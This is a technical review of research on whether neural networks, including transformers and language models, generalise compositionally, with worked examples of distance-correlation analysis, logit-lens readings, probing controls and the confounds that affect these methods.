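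Overgeneralisation means applying a rule where the data contradict it, as in "goed" for "went". The researchers gave some pairs of functions an exceptional meaning and tracked the networks' answers during training. At the peak of overgeneralisation, the transformer applied the general rule to 88% of the exceptions, which a lookup table would not be expected to do. When exceptions made up 0.5% of a function's occurrences, the networks hardly overgeneralised. The same network can thus follow a rule or store an exception, depending on how often the exception occurs.

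### Practice on many small languages

The best-known claim that training alone can make an ordinary network systematic is based on Lake and Baroni's 2023 transformer, which was trained on small invented languages. The training method, meta-learning, prepares a network to learn a new task from examples. For each language, the network receives 14 worked examples in its input and must translate new strings without any change to its weights. Lake and Baroni presented its high accuracy as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, but said they expected it to succeed only on languages like those in training.

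In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) retrained this transformer and an LSTM, and tested three models that Lake and Baroni had released. They distinguish three levels of evidence. The weakest is accuracy on a standard test set, and the next is behaviour on inputs whose structure the tester deliberately varies. The strongest would be recovering an explicit grammar from the network's internal computations, which they did not attempt.

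At the first level, the transformer scored 95.2% on 2,000 new strings from 200 test languages, and the LSTM scored 87.8%. But 178 of the 200 languages reused a set of operation forms from training, close to the 179 that Woydt and colleagues counted. Another 21 combined familiar forms in a new way, and only one contained a new form.

Most of the strings were also easy. The transformer scored over 99% on strings with no operation, but 74.0% when the outermost operation could take several words on both sides. The four string types on which both networks scored above 90% made up 74.2% of the test. Doubling the transformer's width from 128 to 256 added only 2.1 percentage points, so a larger network would probably not have helped much.

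For the second level, Willkomm and colleagues first varied the length of the input. As it grew from two to eight words, the transformer's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5%, and the LSTM's from 98.5% to 10.5%. Both networks could still reproduce at least 99% of the worked examples. If every word carried the same independent risk of error, the transformer's 98.4% at two words would imply about 94% at eight, so accumulated errors on individual words do not explain its decline.

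Accuracy depended on structure even at a fixed length. On seven-word inputs with a rule that swaps the strings on either side of it, the transformer got 74% to 78% right if one side was a single word, but only 36% to 51% if both sides were longer. At nine words, one more than in training, overall accuracy dropped to 16.3%. Lake and Baroni had set productivity aside, so the nine-word result does not contradict them, but the decline from two to eight words occurred at lengths their network was trained on.

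The next tests used rules unlike those in training, where every operation produced at least two symbols. In languages whose operations returned a single word's meaning once, unchanged, the transformer scored 0%, although these operations are simpler than any it had learned. When only one operation in an otherwise ordinary language produced a single symbol, the two networks scored between 1% and 34%, and mostly gave two symbols instead of one. Failure to generalise explains only part of this result, because the transformer could reproduce only 24% to 38% of the worked examples for these rules.

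In a control experiment, the researchers paired a familiar input pattern with 19 output patterns that had appeared in training only with other input patterns. The transformer scored 95% on these new rules, compared with 96% on familiar pairings. It can recombine pieces of rules it has seen in training but struggles with a new kind of piece.

The failure that is hardest to reconcile with the 2023 claim involves only familiar rules. The worked examples demonstrated two operations, f, which swaps the strings on either side of it, and g, which keeps them in order. The transformer then had to translate strings that chained the operations. It got every f-g-f chain wrong when f came before g in the language's list of rules, and 97.4% of g-f-g chains wrong when g came first. (The order of the list determines how the operations nest.)

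Yet when the researchers posed the inner expression and the outer step as separate questions, the transformer answered both correctly in 98.8% of the f-g-f cases and all of the g-f-g cases. It also answered every f-f-f chain of the same length correctly, so the number of operations was not the obstacle. On f-g-f, 80.5% of its answers were the correct answers to f-f-f instead. This is like a network that answers 4 to 1+3 and 2 to 4/2 but gets (1+3)/2 wrong. Other researchers have reported a similar "compositionality gap" in large language models.

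Lake and Baroni's caveat about unfamiliar languages does not apply to these chains, because the lengths and the forms of the rules are all within the training range. Two of their three released models were trained on some deliberately human-like errors, but the third, which was not, fails in the same way. This test also lacks a comparison with people.

Lake responded to the earlier critique by Goodale and Mascarenhas, who had found a string that the released model often got wrong. Lake suggested shuffling the worked examples in case their order was causing the errors. Shuffling raised accuracy from 70% to 86%, with a second possible reading of the string also counted as correct. That supports Lake's suspicion about the order of the examples, but a network that had inferred the rules would not depend on their order.

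### What behaviour can and cannot show

Failure on a combination shows that a network does not apply the rule throughout the range tested, but only if the tester has checked that the network can handle the parts and produce an answer of the required form. The meta-trained networks, for instance, failed on outputs longer than eight symbols partly because they had learned to stop at eight.

Failure on new combinations does not show that a network is holistic, though. A transformer may compute the inner value of a chain of operations correctly but hold it in a form that the next step cannot use. If the layers that divide come before the layers that add, a network can divide a 4 that appears in the input but not a 4 that it has just computed, so it would fail on (1+3)/2.

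Success on new combinations does not settle whether a network uses the rule either. The network may instead average over neighbours, recognise a familiar function under a new name, as Pruthi and colleagues' networks did, or combine larger chunks than the researcher had in mind. A better split can rule out any one of these methods but not every alternative to the rule, which is why Willkomm and colleagues hold that behaviour can expose failures of systematic rule use but cannot show that a network uses rules systematically.

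### Does scale close the gap?

*-CFQ* (2020) extended the Freebase questions to larger training sets and found that more data kept reducing errors, but new combinations remained difficult at every size. More recent work shows that the gap between familiar and new combinations can close under some conditions.

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained standard feedforward networks, which have no attention, on tasks built from modules. Each module is a matrix of weights. Adding up a few modules gives the weights of a small network, and the task is to reproduce that network's output. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the trained networks accounted for 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs on held-out tasks. This was true for all six ways of describing the task to the network, including a sentence and a set of examples.

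Larger networks did better given enough data, even though they had more room to memorise. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can approximate every task in such a family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorising every task would take exponentially more. They did not prove that training will find this efficient solution.

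Networks also failed if a module was missing from training, or if the modules fell into separate groups that never appeared together. They did noticeably worse if a few modules were rare, but not if a few were especially common. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) similarly found that success on images depended on the diversity of the training combinations, not the amount of data.

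A robot-learning experiment in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) fits this pattern, but it cannot separate the effect of a more varied vocabulary from the effect of more training commands. The robot always trained on a third of the possible commands, each made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. When a smaller vocabulary reduced the number of possible commands from 180 to 48, success on untrained commands fell from 85.1% to 29%. The number of training commands also fell, from 60 to 16.

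Training on a wider range of cases does not always let a network handle cases that fall between those it has practised. Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained Lake and Baroni's network without rules of length four. The retrained network could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times, even though its training included shorter and longer rules. Willkomm and colleagues leave open whether a wider range of practice languages would fix the failure on chains or only shift it to other cases.

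The success of scaling also seems to conflict with the near-zero scores that Pruthi and colleagues found. They saw similar trends in a transformer with 12 layers instead of three, and the effect of equivalent sequences persisted when they fine-tuned Gemma 3, a pretrained language model with a billion parameters. The difference in tasks most likely explains the conflict. Redhardt and colleagues add the outputs of their modules together, so no module depends on another's result. Pruthi and colleagues chain their functions, so each one acts on the previous one's output. Writing out the intermediate results turns the chain into a series of single steps, and networks trained to write them out could handle new sequences.

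## Looking for partial results inside the network

If a network computes 1+3 on the way to (1+3)/2, its vectors should contain the value 4 somewhere, and they should contain something similar when the input is (2+2)/2. Behaviour alone cannot show whether the vectors contain these partial results, so researchers look for them in the vectors.

### Comparing distances

One method relies on a simple prediction. If the vector at "+" encodes the sum, two problems with similar sums should have similar vectors at "+". Russin and colleagues tested this in four steps:

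1. Give the network many problems of one form, such as (x₁+x₂)/x₃, and record the vector at "+" for each.
2. For every pair of problems, calculate the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the two vectors.
3. For the same pairs, calculate the absolute difference between the two sums.
4. Correlate the distances with the differences.

They used Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two lists instead of their exact values. Take (1+3)/2, (2+4)/3 and (5+4)/3, whose sums are 4, 6 and 9. The three pairs differ by 2, 3 and 5, which have the ranks 1, 2 and 3. Suppose the distances between the vectors are 1.1, 0.9 and 2.0, with the ranks 2, 1 and 3. If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs, then, without ties,

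$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 2}{3\times 8}=0.5$$

A value of 1 means the orders agree completely, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. A network can encode every sum exactly and still score below 1, for example, if it spaces large numbers so much more tightly than small ones that 8 and 10 lie closer together than 1 and 2.

Representational similarity analysis is the general technique of correlating two sets of pairwise distances. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models is implicitly driven by a Concreteness Effect* (2025) applies it to words, comparing distances in language models with people's choices of the odd word out.

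In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025), language models rated the similarity of integers from 0 to 999. Their ratings blended numerical distance with edit distance, the number of characters one must change, add or delete to turn one numeral into the other. By edit distance, 18 is as close to 8 as it is to 17. This result concerns ratings rather than distances between vectors. If vectors blend the two kinds of distance in the same way, a correlation with numerical difference will understate how much the vectors encode.

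### Partial results in two small transformers

Russin and colleagues examined two transformers from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. Both were trained on the Mathematics Dataset, which contains 112 million problems in arithmetic, algebra, calculus and other areas. One was a standard transformer with about 44 million parameters. The other, the TP-Transformer, had about 49 million and multiplied the output of attention by an extra vector meant to capture each symbol's role in the expression.

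The test used six forms of expression, from (x₁+x₂)/x₃ to (x₁+x₂)/x₃+(x₄+x₅)/x₆, with about 200 problems each. The inputs were single digits, and the answers were positive whole numbers up to 20. The training data contained some problems of the same forms but none of the test problems. Both networks had an encoder, which reads the whole problem, and a decoder, which writes the answer. The correlations for operators come from the last of the encoder's six layers.

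For comparison, Russin and colleagues also calculated "unmatched" correlations, such as one between the distances at x₁ and the differences in x₃.

| Vectors at | Compared with | TP-Transformer | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | the digit's own value | 0.440 | 0.436 |
| Digits | another digit in the problem | 0.086 | 0.087 |
| Operators | the operator's own result | 0.310 | 0.314 |
| Operators | another operator's result | 0.122 | 0.167 |
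| Symbols in a constituent | the constituent's value | 0.201 | 0.189 |

The matched correlations were higher in both networks, so the vectors carried information about the right values at the right symbols. The unmatched correlations were not zero, perhaps partly because a larger sum tends to give a larger quotient. The information also changed from layer to layer. In the TP-Transformer, the vector at "/" seemed to encode the sum in the first layer and the quotient later, the order in which a person would calculate them.

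Russin and colleagues concluded that the networks were surprisingly, though imperfectly, compositional. They suggested that this imperfection might explain why both networks did much worse on problems with larger numbers or more terms. They did not test whether networks with higher correlations did better on these problems.

However, a correlation with the sum does not show that the network added anything. If a vector at "+" held only the two addends, in perpendicular directions, and each addend were equally likely to be any digit from 1 to 9, the distances between such vectors would have a correlation of about 0.6 with the differences between the sums. The measured correlations at "+" on (x₁+x₂)/x₃ were lower, at 0.315 for the TP-Transformer and 0.453 for the standard one. The unmatched comparison does not rule out the possibility that the vectors held only the addends, because it uses the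 results of other operators, not the digits on either side of "+". Russin and colleagues thought it likely that the vectors encoded the digits as well as their sum.

### Correlation and accuracy

Higher accuracy does not always come with higher correlation in these results, as three of the six forms show. Each cell lists the TP-Transformer's result first and the standard transformer's second.

| Form | Accuracy | Correlation, first operation | Correlation, final answer |
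|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁+x₂)/x₃ | 100%, 100% | 0.315, 0.453 | 0.565, 0.539 |
| x₁+x₂*x₃ | 92%, 38% | 0.132, 0.251 | 0.502, 0.381 |
| (x₁+x₂*x₃)/x₄ | 89.5%, 98.5% | 0.141, 0.297 | 0.147, 0.171 |

On x₁+x₂*x₃, the standard transformer got only 38% of the problems right and the TP-Transformer got 92%, but the standard transformer's correlation for the product was almost twice as high. It may have multiplied correctly and then failed to add x₁, which would fit its lower correlation for the final sum. However, a low correlation at an operator does not mean that the network lacks the value. On (x₁+x₂*x₃)/x₄, the standard transformer was almost always right, yet its correlation for the final answer was 0.171. The network could hold the value elsewhere or in a form that distances do not capture.

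Russin and colleagues did not consider the differences in accuracy critical, because the overall pattern was the same in both networks. They also included problems that the networks answered incorrectly in the analysis. On x₁+x₂*x₃, the standard transformer gave wrong answers to more than half of the problems behind the 0.251 correlation. Separate correlations for right and wrong answers would have helped show whether the failure came before or after the multiplication.

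### The logit lens

A language model ends with a matrix that turns its final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. (A token is a character, word or piece of a word.) The logit lens applies this matrix to the vector from an earlier layer:

$$\text{scores at layer } l = W\,h_l$$

Here h_l is the residual stream after layer l and W is the output matrix. The token with the highest score is the one the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. If "4" has the highest score at a middle layer while the model computes (1+3)/2, the partial result can be read from the residual stream at that layer.

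Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, applied the lens to GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model with 44 layers. For sums up to 520, the correct answer typically appeared around layers 35 to 40. In earlier layers, numbers from the question often appeared right after an attention step, so a number can have the highest score only because attention copied it. The model was at most 12% accurate with three numbers, so it is poorly suited to studying partial results.

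The lens can also miss a partial result. It detects only what the vector encodes in the same form as an output, and a network that won't output 4 may store it in a different form.

### Operator precedence in Llama 3.2-3B

In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) could look for partial results with the lens because they used a more capable model, Llama 3.2-3B. They gave it expressions with three digits and two operators, such as 2+3\*3 and (8+4)\*2. Of their 8,547 prompts, they kept the 4,401 that the model answered correctly.

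The partial result had the highest score at some layer in 2,799 of these, or 63.6%, always in layers 16 to 27. It ranked first only after a feedforward step, which transforms each position's vector separately, and never directly after attention. This fits the idea that attention gathers the numbers and the feedforward step combines them. Some of these cases are uninformative because the partial result is also one of the inputs, as with the 3 in 2+3*1.

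The researchers ablated the attention output of one layer at a time, setting it to zero, to find out which layers mattered. Ablating it at layer 0 made 95.7% of the answers wrong, and at layer 1 it made 42.2% wrong. Ablation after layer 19 had little effect. This shows that the model needs early attention, but not that early attention computes partial results, because a model that can't gather its inputs will fail whatever method it uses. Ablation also made partial results appear less often. The largest effects were at layers 5, 11 and 19 according to the paper's text, but at layers 9, 13 and 19 according to a figure caption.

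Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether an operation comes first or second from the vector at its operator, and it was right every time on the test set. However, Llama processes text from left to right, so the vector at the multiplication sign is the same in 2\*3+4 as in 2\*(3+4), unless a single token covers both the sign and the bracket. Multiplication comes first in one expression and second in the other, so no probe could use that vector to tell them apart. The perfect score suggests that the prompts contained an easier cue, such as the operator's position.

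In the last experiment, they tried to reverse the precedence. The correct answer to 3+4*5 is 23, but working from left to right gives 35. They swapped one entry at a time between the vectors at "+" and "*" and measured how much each swap raised the score of 35. They then swapped the most effective entries together, adding one at a time, until the model answered 35. This worked in "multiple instances", but they show only two examples and give no success rate. Because they chose the entries for their effect on the left-to-right answer, one would also want to know how easily the same procedure produces an arbitrary wrong answer.

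Another problem is that the 63.6% covers only the prompts the model answered correctly, just over half of the total. The rate over all prompts would be 33% if partial results never surfaced in the other 4,146, and 81% if they always did. This leaves open whether partial results are more common when the model succeeds or when it fails.

### Probes and copied inputs

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also found that a linear probe could predict the partial result accurately from the first layers onward, long before it appeared in the lens. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight and adds up the products. The usual measure of its success is R², the share of the value's variation that the probe predicts.

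If the vector contains copies of the inputs, a high R² is weak evidence that the network computed the result, because the probe can add two digits itself. The probe can even predict about 88% of the variation in their product if the digits are independent and equally likely to be any from 1 to 9.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) shows how widely such copies spread. Merin made ten versions of a word problem that differed in a single digit, and subtracted the average of the ten vectors from each vector. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could then identify the digit with an average accuracy of 79% to 88% in three language models and at least 92% in a fourth. An ordinary probe, which used one prompt at a time, was 12% to 27% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. Even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence left a readable trace. So an ordinary probe can miss a digit that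 is present, and a successful probe may be reading copies of the inputs.

Merin proposes comparing the probe with an identical one that receives only codes for the inputs. If the original probe does better, the network has combined the inputs, but not necessarily by adding them. A second test uses pairs of problems that differ only in whether the first step is an addition or a subtraction. If the network computes the partial result, a+b should be easier to decode in the addition problem and a−b in the subtraction problem.

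In Ouro-1.4B, a model that applies the same layers several times, the vectors passed this test on problems with the answer a+b−c or a−b−c. The effect accounted for less than 1% of the variation left after removing copies of the inputs and the answer. It could arise because the model computes a+b first, or because it computes the answer and then adds c back.

The result also depends on the choice of probe. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), two kinds of probe were about 92% accurate at identifying the number a model was about to write. A probe that assumes numbers lie on a circle reached about 85%, but a linear probe did poorly on the same vectors.

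Even a partial result that is more than a copy may play no part in the answer. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. The position D of the digit counts from 0 on the right, and the answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D}\right\rfloor \bmod B$$

where the brackets mean rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after division by B. The networks were right on 99.8% of held-out combinations of N and B. Linear probes at the symbol for D recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 and N/B^D with 0.96. A linear prediction from N, B and D themselves reached only 0.25 and 0.50, so the vectors held more than plain copies.

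But probes could recover much of this from the untrained networks, which could not do the task at all. Darade and Thorat then replaced the information that the output positions received from the symbol for D with the corresponding information from another problem. The answer never changed when the two problems differed only in N or only in B, but when they differed only in D, the network gave the other problem's answer 99.8% of the time. The output positions were therefore using that symbol to get D, not N/B^D, although they may compute the quotient themselves from information that arrives by other routes.

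### Where and when partial results appear

Where to look for a partial result depends on the architecture. Russin and colleagues' encoders read in both directions, so the vector at "+" in 1+3 can depend on both digits. Most current language models read only from left to right, so their vector at "+" cannot depend on the 3, and the sum can appear only at the 3 or later.

A partial result may not appear until the very end. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B on sums of three numbers. For roughly the first half of its 32 layers, they replaced the vector at each symbol with an average over many problems containing that symbol, which erased all information about the other numbers. They then let only the last position gather information from the rest, and only for two layers. This restricted model still solved 99.5% of the problems the full model solved, without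 computing A+B at the symbol for B and passing on the result.

The full model might still do so, but blocking the last position's attention at the first of those two layers greatly reduced its accuracy, which suggests that it uses the same route. The restricted model failed almost completely on word problems and Python code, so the finding applies only to plain expressions. For those, a distance correlation measured at "+" would miss the computation, and one measured at the last position would have to separate the partial result from all the inputs that arrive there together.

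Models that write out their reasoning as a chain of thought (CoT) can put partial results into the text. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3, A=?". They trained a separate probe for each layer and position and tested the probes on equations that were not in their training data. Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, the best probe identified B with 50.5% accuracy and A with 17.9%. While the model was writing, accuracy rose to 100% for B and at least 97% for A. Eight other models showed the same pattern. Kudo and colleagues concluded that models work out the partial results as they write.

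Merin could not determine from experiments on the same kind of problem whether the 50.5% reflects an early partial result or only traces of the inputs. When the model had to answer without writing steps, Merin found no sign that the model carried B forward on its own from the equation that defines it.

### Partial results in wrong answers

Wrong answers can show where a computation breaks down. When Llama 3.2-3B made mistakes on Kudo and colleagues' problems, their probe often found the correct value of B at an earlier step, so the model seemed to have had the right partial result and then lost it.

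*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined a different kind of error, which Qwen3-4B made when adding three ten-digit numbers. Each digit of the answer depends on the sum of its column and the carry from the columns to the right. In the model's last layer, the vectors formed ten clusters, one for each possible next digit, and each cluster was divided according to the carry. The vectors behind wrong answers, which were often off by one, tended to lie in the gaps between clusters.

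Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In 123+392+136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the estimated carry into the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to 1. A little noise would not change this carry, but it could push an estimate of 0.98 past 1 and produce a carry of 1 instead of 0. On this account, the model follows the rule of column addition but works with an imprecise partial result. A score that counted only right and wrong answers would not distinguish the resulting errors from those caused by gaps in a lookup table.

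A model can also learn the procedure that uses partial results before it learns to compute those results accurately. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, trained an 86-million-parameter model to write out arithmetic step by step in Indonesian, and examined it at several points during training. While its accuracy was still below 10%, blocking its access to the earlier step it needed already hurt its predictions more than blocking an irrelevant one. The model was using the right steps, but many of the small calculations within them were wrong. As accuracy rose to about 60%, those errors became rarer, and the correct digits became easier to detect in the last layers with both a probe and the logit lens.

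## Interpreting correlations that cross from one symbol to another

A network that evaluates (1+3)/2 by adding and then dividing needs only the sum at "+". The vector there may correlate with the quotient too, and Russin and colleagues found weak correlations of this kind between each operator's vectors and the results of the other operators. It is tempting to treat a leftover correlation as a measure of how far the network falls short of the rule, but it can have four different causes:

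- The test problems tie the sum to the quotient.
- Attention copied information to "+" that the network never uses.
- The vector holds several values, in directions that later layers can read separately.
- The computation is entangled, so the network's value for 1+3 depends on the divisor.

Only entanglement is a departure from the rule.

### The correlation a perfect learner would show

Suppose a hypothetical network's vector at "+" encodes only the sum, so that the distance between two vectors equals the difference between their sums. For the test expressions (1+1)/2, (1+3)/2, (2+4)/2 and (4+5)/3, the sums are 2, 4, 6 and 9, and the quotients are 1, 2, 3 and 3.

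| Pair of problems | Difference in sums | Difference in quotients |
|---|---|---|
| (1+1)/2 and (1+3)/2 | 2 | 1 |
| (1+1)/2 and (2+4)/2 | 4 | 2 |
| (1+1)/2 and (4+5)/3 | 7 | 2 |
| (1+3)/2 and (2+4)/2 | 2 | 1 |
| (1+3)/2 and (4+5)/3 | 5 | 1 |
| (2+4)/2 and (4+5)/3 | 3 | 0 |

If tied values share their average rank, the differences in sums rank 1.5, 4, 6, 1.5, 5 and 3, and the differences in quotients rank 3, 5.5, 5.5, 3, 3 and 1. The Spearman correlation is 0.53. The vector contains no information about the divisor, but it correlates with the quotient because three of the four problems have the same divisor, so a larger sum usually means a larger quotient.

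We can now test the same network on (1+3)/2, (1+3)/4, (3+5)/2 and (3+5)/4, where each sum occurs with each divisor. The quotients differ by 1 and 2 in pairs with equal sums, and by 2, 0, 3 and 1 in pairs with different sums. The average rank of these differences is the same for both groups, so the correlation is 0.

The network did not change, so the 0.53 came from the problems. Before interpreting a leftover correlation, one should therefore compute its floor, the value a perfect learner would produce on the same problems with the same measure.

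The choice of measure matters because a set of problems can be balanced on one measure but not on another. In the second set, the differences are uncorrelated, but the sums and quotients have a correlation of 0.69. A linear probe given only the sum could predict 47% of the variation in the quotient. Balancing can't completely remove this correlation, because the quotient depends on the sum. The divisor is a better target, since an experimenter can choose it independently of the addends.

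A reasonable choice of test problems can raise the floor. Russin and colleagues spread the whole-number answers to their single-digit problems as evenly as they could. Two digits add up to at most 18, so an answer of 10 or more to (x₁+x₂)/x₃ requires a divisor of 1, which makes the sum and the quotient equal. If the answers 1 to 18 were equally common, the correlation between the sum and the quotient would be about 0.70, compared with 0.37 over all 729 expressions. These correlations are between values rather than distances, but the same relationship between sum and quotient also raises the floor for distances.

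In models that read from left to right, the vector at the closing bracket of (1+3)/2 can contain the sum but not the divisor, which comes later. Any correlation with the divisor at that position must come from the choice of problems, so it provides another baseline for interpreting correlations between symbols.

### Holding the sum fixed

If the problems already exist and are not balanced, a partial correlation can estimate how much of the leftover the sum explains. Let V stand for the distances between vectors, S for the differences in sums and Q for the differences in quotients. Then

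$$r_{VQ\cdot S}=\frac{r_{VQ}-r_{VS}\,r_{SQ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{VS}^2)(1-r_{SQ}^2)}}$$

Suppose the distances correlate at 0.8 with the sums and 0.53 with the quotients, and the sums and quotients correlate at 0.53 with each other. If the distances were related to the quotients only through the sums, their correlation with the quotients would be 0.8 × 0.53, or about 0.42. The partial correlation between distances and quotients, controlling for the sums, is 0.21, so the sums don't fully explain the observed 0.53.

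This gives a rough check on Russin and colleagues' results. Dividing the correlation with other operators' results by the correlation with the operators' own results gives about 0.39 for the TP-Transformer and 0.53 for the standard transformer. If the differences in the operators' results were correlated that strongly, that would fully explain the correlation with other operators' results. One could calculate how strongly the differences are correlated from the test problems, but each form of expression would need its own calculation because the published values are averages over several forms.

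The partial correlation used here removes only a linear relationship between ranks. If the network encodes sums on a distorted scale, part of the relationship can remain after the correction. Comparing problems with the same addends, such as (1+3)/2 and (1+3)/4, is safer. These differ only in the divisor, so any difference between their vectors at "+" must come from the divisor.

To estimate how large a correlation chance alone can produce, the experimenter shuffles the quotients among the problems at random, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this many times. The shuffle should move whole problems, not individual pairs. Two hundred problems form 19,900 pairs, but each problem appears in 199 of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence.

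Shuffling all the quotients also destroys their relationship to the sums, so a vector that encodes only the sum can easily outperform the shuffled baseline. Shuffling the quotients only among problems with the same sum preserves that relationship.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind. Its probes predicted whether transplanting a vector from a model's written reasoning would help the model answer correctly. Vectors from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a vector's position. The control shuffled the labels among vectors at the same position, and all 50 main probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

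### Confounds in comparisons of distances

The same problem affects comparisons between whole networks. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, compared image-recognition networks by a method closely related to distance correlation. In the first layer, two networks with heavily randomised weights had a similarity of 0.99, while a trained network and a version of it adapted to another set of images had a similarity of only 0.95. Images that resemble each other as inputs tend to have similar vectors in early layers, whatever the weights, so any two networks look alike there.

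Cui and colleagues corrected for this by regressing the similarities between inputs out of the similarities between vectors. The first figure fell to 0.43 and the second to 0.72, which is the expected order. But with distance correlation, the correction separated all the related networks from random ones only in the first two blocks of layers. It separated at most 8% in the third block and none after that.

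The equivalent correction for (x₁+x₂)/x₃ would remove the differences in each of the three digits. This is easier than in vision because the experimenter knows exactly what the inputs contain. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, warn that regression may not be enough when the confounds are unknown. They built two systems that apply very different mathematical functions to their inputs. The two systems' distances were highly correlated on one set of animals and vehicles, but only weakly correlated on another set from the same population.

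Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured how much the choice of test items matters when the correct arrangement is known. In 15 languages, they compared the distances between vowels in speech models with the distances between the vowels' acoustic frequencies. Pretrained models scored about 0.05 higher than simple spectral features. Choosing a different set of vowels of the same size changed this gap by 0.146 on average. Changing the number of vowels from 5 to 28 made almost no difference. This suggests that adding more arithmetic problems of the same kind will not make up for a poor selection of problems.

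Their results also show why an untrained network is a useful control. The pretrained models had a median correlation of 0.90 with the acoustic distances, but networks of the same design with random weights reached 0.50, so a correlation of that size is not by itself evidence of learning. A network trained only on images reached 0.33.

### Information that attention copied

If the leftover correlation is above its floor, the vector at "+" contains information about the divisor, but the network may not use it. Softmax gives every available position a positive weight. If the query at "+" has a score of 5 with the keys at 1 and 3 and a score of 0 with the other five symbols in (1+3)/2, the divisor still receives about 0.3% of the weight. In a network that reads in both directions, a leftover correlation of exactly zero would therefore be surprising even if the network followed the rule perfectly.

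Random weights can also spread information from one symbol to another, so an untrained network shows how much the architecture spreads by itself. If the trained network has no more information about the divisor at "+" than the untrained one, that information could be there without training. If it has more, the extra information may be useful, or it may be a side effect of something else the network learned.

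To find out whether a network uses the information it contains, one has to change that information and see whether the network's answer changes. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that linear probes could read the nesting depth of brackets from trained transformers, even on inputs unlike those in training, but that removing the directions the probes relied on had almost no effect on the transformers' behaviour.

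Other models fall between the extremes. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations such as which category a concept belongs to were linearly decodable in four language models. Editing the directions that encoded these relations changed word predictions substantially in two Llama models, but often only weakly in Qwen3 14B.

If removing the copy of the divisor at "+" has no effect, that shows only that the network does not need this copy. The division must still use the divisor, and the original remains at the divisor's own position.

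### Why a probe can add

Probes have a floor as well, and it can be very high. Suppose the vector at "+" holds copies of the three digits in perpendicular directions of length 1:

$$v=x_1u_1+x_2u_2+x_3u_3$$

A linear probe that uses u₁+u₂ as its weights returns

$$(u_1+u_2)\cdot v=x_1+x_2$$

The probe recovers the sum perfectly, although the network has only copied the digits. It still recovers the sum perfectly if each digit has an arbitrary code with no numerical order, because it can learn a separate weight for each code.

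A linear probe cannot divide, but it can approximate the quotient from the digits. If the digits are stored as lengths, as above, it can predict about 65% of the variation in the quotient over all 729 expressions. If each digit has a separate code in each position, it can predict about 90%, because an additive approximation captures that share. An R² of 0.90 for the quotient at "+" would therefore be consistent with a vector that contained neither the sum nor the quotient.

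Kudo and colleagues treat high probe accuracy as a sign that the model has already computed a value. That inference requires comparing the probe's accuracy with what the same probe could achieve from the inputs alone, as in the comparison Merin proposes. Testing functions that a linear probe cannot compute from the digits, such as whether the sum is even, also helps.

A probe can also read the answer directly from a token. A single token may contain several digits, and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe for one digit of the answer would then be reading a token that already contains that digit.

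### Probes trained on meaningless targets

A flexible probe may also memorise its targets. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed testing for this by training the same kind of probe on meaningless labels. In the main task, the probe assigned each word to one of 45 part-of-speech categories, using vectors from ELMo, an older language model. In the control task, each word was randomly assigned one of the same 45 categories and kept it wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

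They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large nonlinear probe was nearly as good at learning randomly assigned labels. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the vectors encode parts of speech. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make individual words easier to recognise.

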